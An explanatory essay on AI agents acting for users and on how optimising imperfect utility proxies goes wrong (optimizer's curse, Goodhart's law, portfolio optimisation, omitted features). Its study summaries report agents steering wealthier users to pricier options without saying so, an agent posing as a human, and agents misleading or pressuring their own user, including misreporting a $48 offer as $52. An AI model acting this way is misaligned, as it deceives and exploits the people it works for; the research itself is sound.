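Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) tested in *Et Tu, Brute?* whether agents would use a person's wealth against them. They ran about 325,000 trials on 13 models. The users were 32 invented people, all named Alex, who differed in their finances, employment, health, recent life events and neighbourhood. An agent could look up these attributes or read a ten-email inbox that revealed them. It then searched a fixed catalogue of 200 options and recommended five. The catalogues covered flights from Denver to Chicago, health insurance plans and PhD programmes in computer science. The researchers compared the average price of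 the five recommendations for the 16 wealthy users with that for the 16 poor ones.

Averaged over several kinds of request, wealthy users' flights cost more than poor users' by $198 with Claude Opus 4.8, $177 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and $92 with GPT-5.5. Eight of the 13 models recommended more expensive options to wealthier users in every domain that produced enough valid data. Their effect sizes (Cohen's d, the gap divided by the standard deviation) ranged from 0.26 to 0.85. When the agent had private data about the user, flights cost $85 more for wealthy users and $51 less for poor ones than when it knew nothing about them.

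The financial information caused most of this. When the researchers blocked it, the flight gap fell to $17 or less for every model. Blocking employment data instead often made the gap larger. GPT-5.5's insurance gap rose from $122 to $171 a month, apparently because the model relied more on the financial data that remained. Reading less email didn't reliably shrink the gap either. Opus 4.8's flight gap was $248 after two emails and $59 when it could read all ten. The researchers think that agents open the financial emails first and that the emails they read later dilute the effect.

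This doesn't obviously harm a user who just asks "Find me a flight". Rich people probably value their time more, and a human travel agent would take that into account. Priyanshu and colleagues acknowledge the ambiguity, and they measured prices, not whether anyone was better off. Requests for the cheapest flight are a cleaner test. For these, Gemini 2.5 Flash's recommendations averaged $336 for wealthy users and $128 for poor ones. Both groups had the same catalogue, so the wealthy users could have had the cheaper list, and the models seldom told them so. One explanation the researchers offer is that the model interprets "cheapest" relative to its estimate of what the person can comfortably afford.

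However, the same gap was only $21 for GPT-5 and $20 for Opus 4.8. The researchers call this phenomenon *adversarial delegation*, but the name fits Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older model, much better than the other two. Opus 4.8 had the largest overall effect, at $198, but mostly followed instructions about price, so most of that effect presumably comes from requests that didn't specify a price preference. A numerical limit ("Under $200") worked better than the word "cheapest", bringing the gap close to zero for most of the capable models, though not for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

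The experiment probably exaggerates how clearly a real inbox would reveal someone's finances. One of the ten emails in the wealthy user's inbox mentioned capital gains of $847,000, and the matching email in the poor user's inbox mentioned an income of $31,400. Each trial was also a single request, so the user had no chance to object.

### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) is probably the closest thing to a field test of agents working from short instructions. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to sell and buy, what prices they had in mind and how their agent should behave. Anthropic turned the answers into instructions for each person's agent, gave each person a budget of $100 and let the agents trade with one another on Slack. The agents couldn't go back to the people they represented, even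 to get a deal approved.

Four markets ran in parallel, and the participants didn't learn which was real until they had completed a survey about all four. In two of the markets, including the real one, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest model. The agents in the real market struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and people then brought in the goods and exchanged them.

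One employee's agent bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. Anthropic remarked on how accurately the agent had modelled his taste, but the value of a snowboard also depends on how many you have. Suppose the first was worth $300 to him and a second would be worth $30 as a spare. A function that scores each item separately values the second at $300 too, so buying it for $150 looks like a bargain when it is actually a loss of $120. The agent could have had every feature of the snowboard right and still made this mistake, because it also needed to account for what he already owned.

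The agents filled other gaps by making things up. While two of them were negotiating a day out with an employee's dog, which did go ahead, one apologised for a slow reply and said it had been busy moving into a new place. Anthropic suspects the model was playing the part of a human on the internet.

In the mixed markets, people with Opus completed about two more deals than people with Haiku. Across all four markets, Opus got $2.68 more for the same item as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was $12. The same broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

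Instructions to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on whether items sold or on what buyers paid. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had also asked for about $26 more in their interviews. Once Anthropic accounted for that, the difference was no longer significant. As with the $200 limit on flights, a number seems to have influenced the agents more than a description did. The participants chose their own instructions, and Claude judged afterwards which ones were aggressive, so this was not a randomised comparison. Anthropic notes that an earlier experiment by other researchers found that prompting did affect results.

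### Were people happy with their agents?

Project Deal's participants said they were broadly satisfied, and most would do it again. They rated the fairness of individual deals at around 4 on a scale where 1 meant unfair to one party and 7 meant unfair to the other. 46% said they would pay for such a service, which is high for a week-old experiment whose agents had so little to go on, and the deals were for things people wanted, at least some of the time. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* also found that people were keener to automate a task when they expected it to save them money. However, Project Deal's participants were volunteers from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, they were spending $100 that Anthropic had given them, and saying in a survey that they would pay did not commit them to paying.

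Their satisfaction also barely depended on which model they had. The average fairness rating was 4.05 for Opus's deals and 4.06 for Haiku's. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker model didn't notice their disadvantage. The fairness ratings support this, but the rankings are less conclusive. If nobody could tell the difference, a split at least that uneven would come up about a third of the time, but 17 out of 28 is also what one would expect if a fifth of people could tell and the rest chose at random. Someone could also reasonably care more about getting the right books than about a couple of dollars.

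*Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) makes a stronger case for letting agents act alone. Its 243 participants traded coloured chips in groups of three, with an AI that could suggest offers, comment on the player's own offers or take the turn itself. The groups' total gains rose significantly only when the AI could take the turn. It proposed good trades in the other modes as well, but people changed or ignored them. Even so, 44% of participants preferred the version that made suggestions and only 19% preferred the one that acted for them. This reluctance to delegate reduced their gains. But the game assigned each player an exact value for every chip, so the agents had no gaps to fill. The study therefore shows what a capable agent can do with a correct utility function, which no shopper can give it.

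Even a complete description of the user's preferences may not determine how an agent behaves. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, ran 11,200 negotiations between language models. Some agents had a full description of their user's preferences and worked alone. Others had no description but could consult the user, played by another language model, before and during the negotiation. The agents with a user earned 13.7% more on average. When the user talked with the agent at the start and then sent only neutral messages, the gain was 7.0%. Agents with a user tended to open with bolder offers, so agents may bargain too timidly by default.

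Having a user also made agents behave worse. In 14.3% of games, they misled or pressured the user they were working for. One agent reported that the other side was offering $52 when the offer was $48.

### Agreeing with your own agent

Satisfaction is good evidence about an agent only if people judge it against their own preferences. *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (Fell, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that they do. Twelve people in the UK helped to build agents that would represent them on household energy. The language model GPT-5 wrote a description of each person from a survey of their values, personality and home. In an interview of about an hour, participants corrected the description and compared the agent's answers with their own in a few test scenarios. Where the answers differed too much, they had Fell's system revise the description. In a survey afterwards, 10 of the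 12 strongly agreed that their agent represented their preferences well.

The same survey had opened with a new set of scenarios, which the participants and their agents answered separately. The participants didn't see how the two sets of answers compared. Agreement between participant and agent ranged from almost none to nearly complete. The agents never chose "neither support nor oppose", an option the participants sometimes used, and their answers were more alike and more strongly worded than the participants'. The agents matched their participants best on questions where the participants agreed with one another, which is where it mattered least whom an agent represented.

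People and their agents differed most on topics the description did not cover. Nobody had discussed electric cars in the interviews, and one new scenario proposed slowing car charging when little renewable power was available. Every time a person and their agent took opposite sides on this, the agent was in favour and the person was against. The people worried about needing the car in a hurry, while the agents wrote about managing the grid and about their principal's "core values". Agents could also apply a correction too broadly. One participant had opposed discounted tariffs for struggling households, and Fell's system added this to the description. The agent then opposed a later proposal that involved such a tariff, but the participant was neutral about it.

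Several participants adopted the agent's view, which makes this more than an accuracy problem. One wanted discounted tariffs to vary by time of day, partly so that people would not "just sit and watch your TV all day". The agent instead stressed how hard it is for some households to shift their electricity use. The participant decided that it had "very, very cleverly captured everything that I would want". Fell calls the process an "overtrust engine". People had helped to make the agent, they had seen it improve on a handful of examples, and its answers were general and flattering enough to seem personal.

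In some of these cases, the agent may have helped people work out what they thought. One man had objected to automated control of his appliances, but realised from the agent's answer that he only minded a third party controlling them. Few people have settled opinions about energy tariffs, and Fell accepts that the later survey answers are not a stable standard for scoring the agents. With twelve participants and one model, the study can't show how common either kind of case is. But if people's views move towards the agent's, their approval will overstate how well it captured the views they started with.

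At first, all the participants wanted an agent that would advise them and act only with their permission. But they wanted an agent because they disliked dealing with energy bills, so it is doubtful that they would read its advice carefully.

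## How search magnifies errors in the function

A proxy will score some options too high and others too low, whether it comes from forty questions or from a language model's guesses. Even if it errs upwards as often as downwards, the errors won't cancel out as they would if the program picked options at random. The program picks the option with the highest score, and an option is more likely to come top if its error is large and positive.

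### The optimizer's curse

Suppose the flight agent is also booking a hotel, and every hotel in Washington is worth exactly 10 to the traveller. The agent doesn't know this, so it estimates each hotel's value and books the one with the highest estimate. Its errors are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2, so no single estimate is biased. But the highest of 10 estimates is about 13.1 on average, the highest of 100 is 15.0 and the highest of 1,000 is 16.5. The traveller always gets a hotel worth 10, so the more hotels the agent compares, the further its choice falls short of the estimate on average.

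Smith and Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). It is closely related to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has probably overestimated the item's value.

The curse is milder when the options' true values differ more, because the best option is then more likely to be chosen. Smith and Winkler simulated a choice among three options with evenly spaced true values. When the true values were all equal, the estimate for the chosen option was too high by an average of 0.85 standard deviations of the error. With one standard deviation between neighbouring options, the average overestimate fell to 0.54 and the best option was chosen 73% of the time. With three, it fell to 0.07 and the best option was chosen 98% of the time. The original paper gave much smaller overestimates, such as 0.22 instead of 0.54, because of a simulation mistake that Smith and Winkler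 (2007) corrected.

Gelman (2026) stresses in *The optimizer's curse* that the curse is an over-optimistic estimate, not a bad decision. In the hotel example, the agent could not have chosen better. But the estimate causes trouble if someone uses it for another decision, such as whether the trip is worth taking or the agent is worth its subscription fee. Adding up the agent's scores over a hundred bookings doesn't average out the error, because each time the agent chose a hotel it had probably overestimated.

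However, the decisions themselves can suffer if the agent knows some options much better than others. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, an entry in an online encyclopedia that covers AI alignment, gives the example of five actions worth $10 each, which the agent estimates with a standard deviation of $2, and five that lose $20 each, which it estimates with a standard deviation of $100. One of the losing actions gets the highest estimate about nine times in ten. By the same reasoning, a top-rated hotel with three reviews is a riskier choice than one with three thousand, even if neither rating is biased.

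### When more search still helps

"Goodhart's Curse" is Yudkowsky's name for the combination of the optimizer's curse with Goodhart's law. A program that maximises U will tend to find outcomes where U is higher than V, because a large error is one way for an outcome to get a high score. Arbital's entry on the curse describes powerful optimisation as "strongly liable to blow up anything we'd regard as an error" in the function. But according to the entry, nobody had yet written out the exact conditions for the curse convincingly, and it does little damage in a case from the researcher Scott Garrabrant.

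Now suppose the hotels do differ. Their true values V average 10 with a standard deviation of 2, the errors X average zero with the same standard deviation, and both are normally distributed and independent. The agent sees only U = V + X. If a hotel scores 18, which is 8 above average, then on average 4 of those 8 points reflect a higher true value and 4 are error, because V and X have the same standard deviation. The table shows the average result for the hotel with the highest score.

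| Hotels searched | Apparent gain over a random hotel | True gain | True gain if the agent could see V |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 4.4 | 2.2 | 3.1 |
| 100 | 7.1 | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | 4.6 | 6.5 |

However many hotels the agent searches, the traveller gets half the gain predicted by the score, and about 71% of what the agent could achieve with perfect knowledge. Searching 1,000 hotels is therefore still better than searching 100. In general, the true gain is the apparent gain multiplied by Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)), where Var is the variance, or squared standard deviation. That fraction can be small but is never negative, so an imperfect proxy isn't enough, by itself, to make hard optimisation harmful.

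### Heavy tails

The normal distribution makes extreme errors very rare. As *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* points out, if a normal quantity is at least four standard deviations above its mean, the chance that it is at least five above is less than 1%. A high score is therefore very unlikely to come from a huge error alone. It is much more likely to come from a fairly good hotel with a fairly large error.

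Many quantities are *heavy-tailed*, which means that the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. Suppose, for example, that the chance of an error exceeding x is 1/x³ for any x above 1. About half of the errors that exceed 4 then also exceed 5. When the errors are heavy-tailed and the true values are not, the highest scores usually come from a single enormous error.

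For example, suppose half the hotels are good, with a true value of 4, and half are bad, with a true value of 0. Each hotel's score is its true value plus an error drawn from the distribution above, and the agent books at random among the hotels that reach some minimum score.

| Minimum score | Hotels that reach it | Chance that the booked hotel is good |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | All | 50% |
| 5 | 1 in 2 | 99% |
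| 10 | 1 in 355 | 82% |
| 20 | 1 in 5,400 | 66% |
| 100 | 1 in 940,000 | 53% |

A minimum score of 5 works extremely well, because nearly every good hotel scores above it and hardly any bad one does. To score above 100, though, a bad hotel needs an error above 100 and a good one needs an error above 96, which is almost as rare, so a score that high is very weak evidence of whether the hotel is good. If the errors were normal with the same mean and standard deviation, the chance of a good hotel would be above 99.99% at a minimum score of 5 and would keep rising as the minimum rose.

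Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general version of this in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They assume that V and the error are independent. If the error is heavy-tailed (in a slightly stronger sense than the one above) and V has a sufficiently lighter tail, then as the minimum score rises, the expected V of the options that reach it returns to the average for all options, which they call "catastrophic Goodhart". If the error's tail is instead lighter than any exponential, like that of the normal distribution, and V has no upper limit, expected V grows without limit.

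"Catastrophic" seems too strong for the first result, since the traveller ends up no worse off than with a random hotel. Even the 1-in-5,400 hotel is good about two times in three. But the best amount of search may be surprisingly small. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) gives a rule of thumb for cases where the true value has an upper limit and the errors follow a power law, like the 1/x³ above. If the proxy's correlation with V is 0.9, the program should not narrow its choice beyond about the top 49%. With a correlation of 0.99, the limit is about 14%, and choosing from the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. In the hotel example, the correlation is 0.92 and the rule gives 43%, close to the actual peak in the chance of a good hotel, which comes when about half of the hotels pass. With normally distributed errors there is no such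 limit, so a designer who knows only the correlation can't tell how hard the program should search.

Finding out which kind of tail a proxy has is hard, because extreme errors are rare in any sample. Kwa and colleagues examined two modest-sized reward models. They used both to score 30,000 strings of random text fragments, and the larger one to score 16,000 passages written by a chatbot. They also searched for text that would score unusually highly. The scores were mostly consistent with light tails, which suggests that the errors have light tails too. But Kwa and colleagues also note that measured curves show true quality eventually falling when developers optimise hard against a reward model. Light-tailed errors would rule out this fall only if they were independent of V, which they probably aren't.

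### Errors that depend on the option

If the proxy's error is independent of an option's true value, selecting on the proxy never gives a worse result on average than choosing at random. For any given error, a better option is more likely to reach the minimum score, so selection can only favour better options. This guarantee no longer holds if bad options tend to have larger positive errors than good ones.

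Suppose the good hotels have so many reviews that their errors are always 1.5, while the bad hotels have few reviews and keep the heavy-tailed errors, which also average 1.5. The proxy then doesn't favour either group on average. A minimum score of 5 still gives a 99% chance of a good hotel, but a minimum of 10 gives no chance, because every good hotel scores 5.5. The bargain ticket with the two-day layover is similar, because the layover makes the ticket cheap and the trip miserable.

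El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that as a program selects harder on the proxy U, the expected value of the goal V can fall without limit. In their example, the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of V, but its tail is heavier where V is lower. A test on random options would have shown that U was unbiased and highly correlated with V.

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* works out two cases without assuming independence. If V and the error are both normal, dependence changes only how much of the apparent gain is real. The fraction becomes

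(Var(V) + Cov) / (Var(V) + Var(X) + 2Cov)

where Cov is the covariance of V and X, which is negative if better options tend to have lower errors. The fraction stays positive as long as V varies more than the error. If the error varies more, it can be negative. For example, variances of 4 and 16 with a covariance of −6 give −0.25, so each extra point of U costs a quarter of a point of V. But such a proxy does harm from the start, so even a light search would expose it. Under the normal distribution there is no proxy that helps at first and then turns harmful.

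The outcome is worse in the paper's other case, where the error is heavy-tailed and tends to be large when V is small. Hard selection then drives V down to its minimum. In one version, doubling the minimum score divides expected V by four. V falls faster when the error's tail is lighter, so a designer can't rely on lighter tails to prevent this.

*When is Goodhart catastrophic?* suggests that ambitious plans are both more consequential and harder to evaluate, which would make the errors largest where the stakes are highest. But it could also help if the error depends on an option's true value. A correct formal proof is easy to check, so in formal mathematics the best options may have the smallest errors.

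In a toy model, El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a program that changes the person it serves, which seems a likely source of dependence in practice. A recommender learns from a user whose tastes drift towards whatever it has already shown them. The proxy's only error was to give the user's original taste ten times too much weight, and its correlation with the true goal was 0.8. Out of 100,000 versions of the recommender, the one with the highest proxy score had a true value of 986, while the highest true value was 56,539.

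Manheim and Garrabrant's *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018) sorts these failures into four types. In *regressional* Goodhart, selecting for a high score also selects for noise, as with the independent errors above. In *extremal* Goodhart, the usual relationship between the proxy and the goal no longer holds at extreme values, as with the layover ticket. In *causal* Goodhart, the program raises the proxy in a way that doesn't affect the goal, like warming a thermometer to heat a room. In *adversarial* Goodhart, other people exploit the proxy, like sellers who rewrite product descriptions to appeal to shopping agents.

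### Small errors in many weights

In the hotel examples, each option has its own error. A fitted function usually has errors in its weights instead, and a single wrong weight affects the score of every option. When there are many weights, how much utility the person loses from these errors depends on the form of the utility function, but the answer is simple in one fairly realistic case.

Suppose an agent divides a household's budget among k goods. The household's true utility is

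V = c₁ log f₁ + … + cₖ log fₖ

where fⱼ is the fraction of the budget spent on good j and cⱼ is that good's weight. The logarithm means that each extra dollar spent on a good adds less than the one before. The best plan is to spend in proportion to the weights, so good j gets cⱼ/C of the budget, where C is the sum of the weights. An agent with the estimated weights ĉⱼ, which add up to Ĉ, spends ĉⱼ/Ĉ instead. Subtracting the utility of the agent's plan from that of the best plan gives the loss:

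L = Σ cⱼ log(cⱼ/ĉⱼ) + C log(Ĉ/C)

This is C times the *KL divergence* of the agent's spending shares from the ideal ones. KL divergence is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and it applies here because the shares add up to 1.

Suppose the agent is as likely to overestimate a weight by some factor as to underestimate it by the same factor, and the logarithm of that factor is normally distributed with standard deviation σ. The first term then averages zero, but the second doesn't, because overestimates add more to the total than underestimates remove. For example, doubling a weight of 1 adds 1, but halving it removes only 0.5. With many goods, Ĉ is about e^(σ²/2) times C, so the average loss is about Cσ²/2.

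If the goods matter about equally, C is proportional to k, and both the loss and the amount at stake grow in step with the number of goods. The household would lose the same utility if its budget shrank by a fraction 1 − e^(−σ²/2), which doesn't depend on k. Weights that are typically wrong by about 20% (σ = 0.2) lose as much utility as a 2% budget cut. The equivalent cut is 12% at σ = 0.5 and 39% at σ = 1, where a typical weight is wrong by a factor of almost three. So a function with fifty weights isn't necessarily worse than one with five, and avoiding large errors is much more important than avoiding small ones.

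The result is this mild because diminishing returns lead the agent to buy some of everything. But if a good's estimated weight is zero, the agent spends nothing on it, and the loss is infinite. Diminishing returns also don't protect against errors when the agent must choose a single item, such as a plane ticket.

### Optimised portfolios

The best measurements of these effects probably come from investment. Harry Markowitz's 1952 *mean–variance* method divides money among assets by trading off the portfolio's expected return against its variance. An investor's true utility function may not have this form, and the expected returns, variances and correlations are all estimates. Researchers have studied the errors from the form and from the estimates separately.

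Using the simplified formula usually makes very little difference. For an investor whose utility is the logarithm of wealth and who faces an equal chance of gaining or losing 20%, the exact expected change in utility is −0.0204, and the mean minus half the variance gives −0.0200. For a gamble of plus or minus 90%, the figures are −0.83 and −0.41, but few diversified portfolios are that volatile. According to *Mean-Variance Versus Direct Utility Maximization* (1984), Levy and Markowitz found in *Approximating expected utility by a function of mean and variance* (1979) that investors with various utility functions could typically do very well knowing only each portfolio's mean and variance.

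The approximation also works well when a program optimises it. *Mean-Variance Approximations to Expected Logarithmic Utility* used historical returns to compare portfolios that maximised logarithmic utility with those that maximised a mean–variance formula, and the two were nearly identical in many cases. Whelan (2026) added the next term of the approximation in *A Simple Expected-Utility Foundation for Mean-Variance Portfolio Choice* and found that the optimal portfolio hardly changed.

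Michaud (1989), in *The Markowitz Optimization Enigma*, argued that the method's major problem is that it tends to maximise the effects of errors in its estimated inputs. An asset that was lucky in the past looks better than it is, so the optimiser buys too much of it. Michaud warned that an unconstrained optimiser could do worse than putting the same amount into every asset. DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009) estimated that, to beat this equal split, the optimiser would need about 3,000 months (250 years) of returns for 25 assets and about 6,000 months (500 years) for 50.

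Gelmini and Uberti repeated the 2009 comparison with data up to 2023 in *The equally weighted portfolio still remains a challenging benchmark* (2024). Each month, they applied every method to the previous ten years of returns to choose a portfolio for the next month. The table gives results for two of the six datasets, one made up mostly of US industries and the other mostly of groups of stocks sorted by size and by book value relative to market price. The figures are monthly Sharpe ratios (the average return above the risk-free rate divided by the standard deviation of returns).

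| Method | Industries (11 assets) | Size and book value (24 assets) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Optimiser, judged on the data it was fitted to | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| Optimiser, judged on later months | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Optimiser that cannot bet against assets | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| Lowest variance, ignoring expected returns | 0.21 | −0.33 |
| Equal split | 0.22 | 0.19 |

On the industry data, the optimiser lost nearly nine-tenths of its apparent performance and did much worse than an equal split. Market changes and trading costs presumably caused some of that drop, but a method that ignored the estimates of expected returns nearly matched the equal split. On the other dataset, the optimiser kept most of its apparent advantage and did twice as well as the equal split. Forbidding bets against assets helped where the estimates were misleading and hurt where they were useful. None of the methods that Gelmini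 and Uberti tried beat the equal split significantly on every dataset and measure.

Yuan and Zhou (2023), in *Why Naive 1/N Diversification Is Not So Naive*, explain why the optimiser needs so much data. With many assets, it achieves only a fraction of the best possible Sharpe ratio, and the fraction depends on the number of assets per month of data. For 25 assets, ten years of monthly returns and a market like that of large US companies, their formula gives about 27%. If the equal split achieves 85% of the best possible ratio, the optimiser needs more than 3,200 months of data to overtake it, which is close to the 2009 estimate.

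The 85% is important, though. Yuan and Zhou also prove that an equal split is optimal for a large number of assets if one common factor drives their returns and the remaining risks average out. So the optimiser may do worse partly because an equal split is unusually good for stocks. Flights have no obvious equivalent, because a person can't buy a little of every ticket and a random ticket is usually bad.

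Investment researchers also disagree about how serious the problem is. Mark Kritzman's *Are Optimizers Error Maximizers?* (2006) dismissed Michaud's account as hype, and Michaud (2019) replied. The textbook chapter *Error Maximization* agrees that optimisers put too much into assets with overestimated returns, and that adding more asset classes usually makes the problem worse, but it calls the claim that optimised portfolios are hypersensitive to such errors a fallacy. That objection has some merit, because if two assets are near substitutes, a tiny error can move all the money from one to the other without changing the investor's results much. However, Gelmini and Uberti measured results rather than holdings, and the results were poor on the industry data.

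### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy for the optimizer's curse is to treat an estimate as evidence about an option's value, and not as the value itself. The agent starts with a *prior*, which is a probability distribution for how good hotels usually are. It then uses Bayes' rule to combine the prior with the estimate. If the true values and the errors are both normal, the result is

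revised value = prior mean + Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)) × (estimate − prior mean)

Statisticians call this *shrinkage*, because it moves every estimate towards the mean. Suppose hotels' true values average 10 with a standard deviation of 2. A well-reviewed hotel has an estimate of 18 and an error with a standard deviation of 2, so the agent keeps 4/8 of the estimate's distance from the mean and revises it to 14. A new hotel has an estimate of 20 but an error with a standard deviation of 4, so the agent keeps 4/20 of the distance and revises the estimate to 12. Shrinkage therefore leads the agent to book the well-reviewed hotel instead of the new one. If the prior and the error sizes are correct, the value the traveller gets will on average match the agent's prediction, however many hotels it searches.

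If all the estimates are equally noisy, shrinkage applies the same formula to every hotel and the ranking doesn't change. The traveller has more realistic expectations but still chooses the same hotel.

Several readers of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an explanation of Smith and Winkler's method, asked where the prior should come from. One answer is to estimate it from the options themselves, using what statisticians call a hierarchical model. If the estimates for 1,000 hotels have a variance of 8, and the agent knows that the errors have a variance of 4, then the true values must have a variance of about 4. Gelman recommends this approach. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) applies it to collections of experiments and lets the amount of shrinkage vary between experiments.

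But the agent still has to know how large the errors are. Arbital objects that if the prior or the error sizes are badly wrong anywhere, a wide search will tend to find those places. Suppose a few hotels buy fake reviews, so the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of 10, but the agent assumes the usual 2. If one of these hotels has an estimate of 30, the agent revises it to 20 and probably books it. With the correct error size, the revised value would have been 10.8, barely better than an average hotel.

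The shape of the error distribution also matters. In the earlier example with heavy tails, a hotel that scores 100 has a 54% chance of being good and one that scores 5.5 has a 99% chance. An agent that knew this would book the lower-scoring hotel, while one that assumed normal errors would be almost certain that the hotel scoring 100 was good.

In practice, shrinkage may not help much even when experts design it. Gelmini and Uberti tested a well-known version, the Bayes–Stein method, which shrinks the estimates of expected returns before optimising. It raised the optimiser's Sharpe ratio from 0.06 to 0.07 on the industry data and from 0.42 to 0.46 on the other dataset.

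The agent can also recheck the top few candidates using new information, for example by calling the hotel. The errors in the new estimates didn't affect which candidates were chosen, so the new estimates don't have the same upward bias. But if the agent scores the new information with the same function, it will repeat any mistake in the function itself, such as a missing feature.

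## What happens to the things the function leaves out

The computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) warned in *Of myths and moonshine* that a system whose objective depends on only some of the variables will often set the others to extreme values. He compared this to the story of King Midas: "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want."

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved a version of Russell's claim in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021). Neth has since examined when optimising an incomplete utility function leaves the principal worse off.

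### A world with limited resources

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, an outcome is a list of numbers, one for each feature the principal cares about. More of any feature is better if the others stay the same (a bad thing like travel time can go in as time saved). Each feature has a floor, the lowest value it can take. Raising any feature uses more resources, such as money, time or attention, and total resource use can't exceed a fixed limit. True utility V depends on all the features, but the proxy U depends on only some of them. The program changes the outcome until U is as high as possible.

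The main example in "Consequences of Misaligned AI" is a system that recommends content. The designers care about ad revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community, and their true utility, V, is the sum of the four. The example represents users' limited attention by capping the sum of the four numbers' squares at 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard, so the designers put only revenue and engagement quality into the proxy. In the simulation, V rose at first, then levelled off and fell below its starting value. It also ended below its starting value for every other choice of two features.

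For example, suppose revenue and engagement both start at 1, diversity and well-being both start at 7, and all the floors are zero. The program raises the first two equally and lowers the other two equally.

| Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | True utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

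The program reaches the best possible outcome and then keeps going. V doesn't fall below its starting value until the proxy has made about 99% of its total gain, so the designers could have watched both numbers for a long time without seeing a reason to stop.

### Why omitted features end up at their floors

In the last row, both omitted features are at zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this always happens in their model once the program has maximised the proxy. Suppose diversity were still above its floor when U was at its maximum.

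1. Lower diversity slightly. U stays the same, because diversity isn't in it.
2. The total cost falls, because every feature uses up resources. Some of the budget is now unspent.
3. Spend it on a feature that is in the proxy, such as revenue. Costs change continuously, so some small increase must be affordable.
4. U is now higher than before. But U was already at its maximum, so this is impossible.

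The same argument works for any omitted feature, and for any proxy that rises with each of the features it includes.

V doesn't appear in the proof, so, as Neth points out, the theorem also covers proxies made of things the principal doesn't value at all. If a school cares only about understanding but maximises test scores, and the two compete for class time, understanding falls to its minimum. This is one explanation of why a correlation that held before optimisation can disappear during it.

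It also means that the theorem alone doesn't show that anything bad has happened. In another of Neth's examples, x + y can be at most 5, true utility is x + 2y and the proxy is y. If the floors are zero, maximising the proxy gives y = 5 and x = 0. This is also the best outcome for the principal, because a unit of y uses as much of the total as a unit of x and is worth twice as much.

### Happiness and beauty

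In Neth's main example, x is happiness, y is beauty, true utility is x + y, and neither feature can go below zero. The resource constraint is

2^x + 2^y ≤ 20

so each extra unit of a feature costs twice as much as the one before. Raising happiness from 3 to 4 uses 8 units of the budget, and raising it from 4 to 5 would use 16.

The best plan splits the budget equally, so 2^x = 2^y = 10, x and y are both about 3.32, and V is about 6.64. If the proxy includes only happiness because beauty is hard to measure, optimising it drives beauty to zero. Zero beauty still uses 2^0 = 1 unit of the budget, which leaves 19 for happiness. Then x and V both equal log₂ 19, or about 4.25, which is about a third below the best possible V.

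Whether the principal loses by using the program depends on the starting point. V falls from 6 to 4.25 if the program starts from (3, 3), but rises from 4 to 4.25 if it starts from (2, 2). The table shows one route from (3, 3), in which the program first uses the unused budget and then starts to reduce beauty.

| Stage | Happiness | Beauty | True utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6 |
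| Budget fully spent | 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| One unit of beauty given up | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Two units given up | 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| Proxy maximised | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

The trades get steadily worse. Giving up the first unit of beauty adds 0.42 units of happiness, while giving up the last adds only 0.08. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe this using a feature's *sensitivity*, which is roughly how much V would rise if a little more of the budget went to that feature. At (4, 2), beauty is four times as sensitive as happiness, so the principal would want to move resources back to beauty. The program keeps moving them the other way because beauty adds nothing to U.

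If the program could hold beauty constant, the problem would go away. It would stop at 6.58 when starting from (3, 3), which is very close to the best possible, and at 6 when starting from (2, 2). Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that when the omitted features stay fixed, and the proxy scores the included ones correctly given those fixed values, every gain in U is an equal gain in V. They acknowledge that keeping the omitted features fixed is hard, since the program would have to avoid changing a large set of features that nobody has listed.

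### How bad can it get?

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also asked when maximising an incomplete proxy can do unlimited harm. Their answer is a condition that Neth calls *Compactness*. It requires that, for every level of true utility, the set of outcomes that are at least that good and that available resources allow, ignoring the floors, is closed and bounded. Loosely, if you keep changing the world in any one direction, you eventually exceed the available resources or fall below that level of utility.

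The happiness and beauty example meets this condition. If beauty's floor were −10 instead of 0, the program would gain another 0.07 units of happiness by giving up ten more units of beauty, and V would end at about −5.7. The example with x + 2y doesn't meet it, because the budget always allows giving up two more units of x for one of y, and doing so never changes V.

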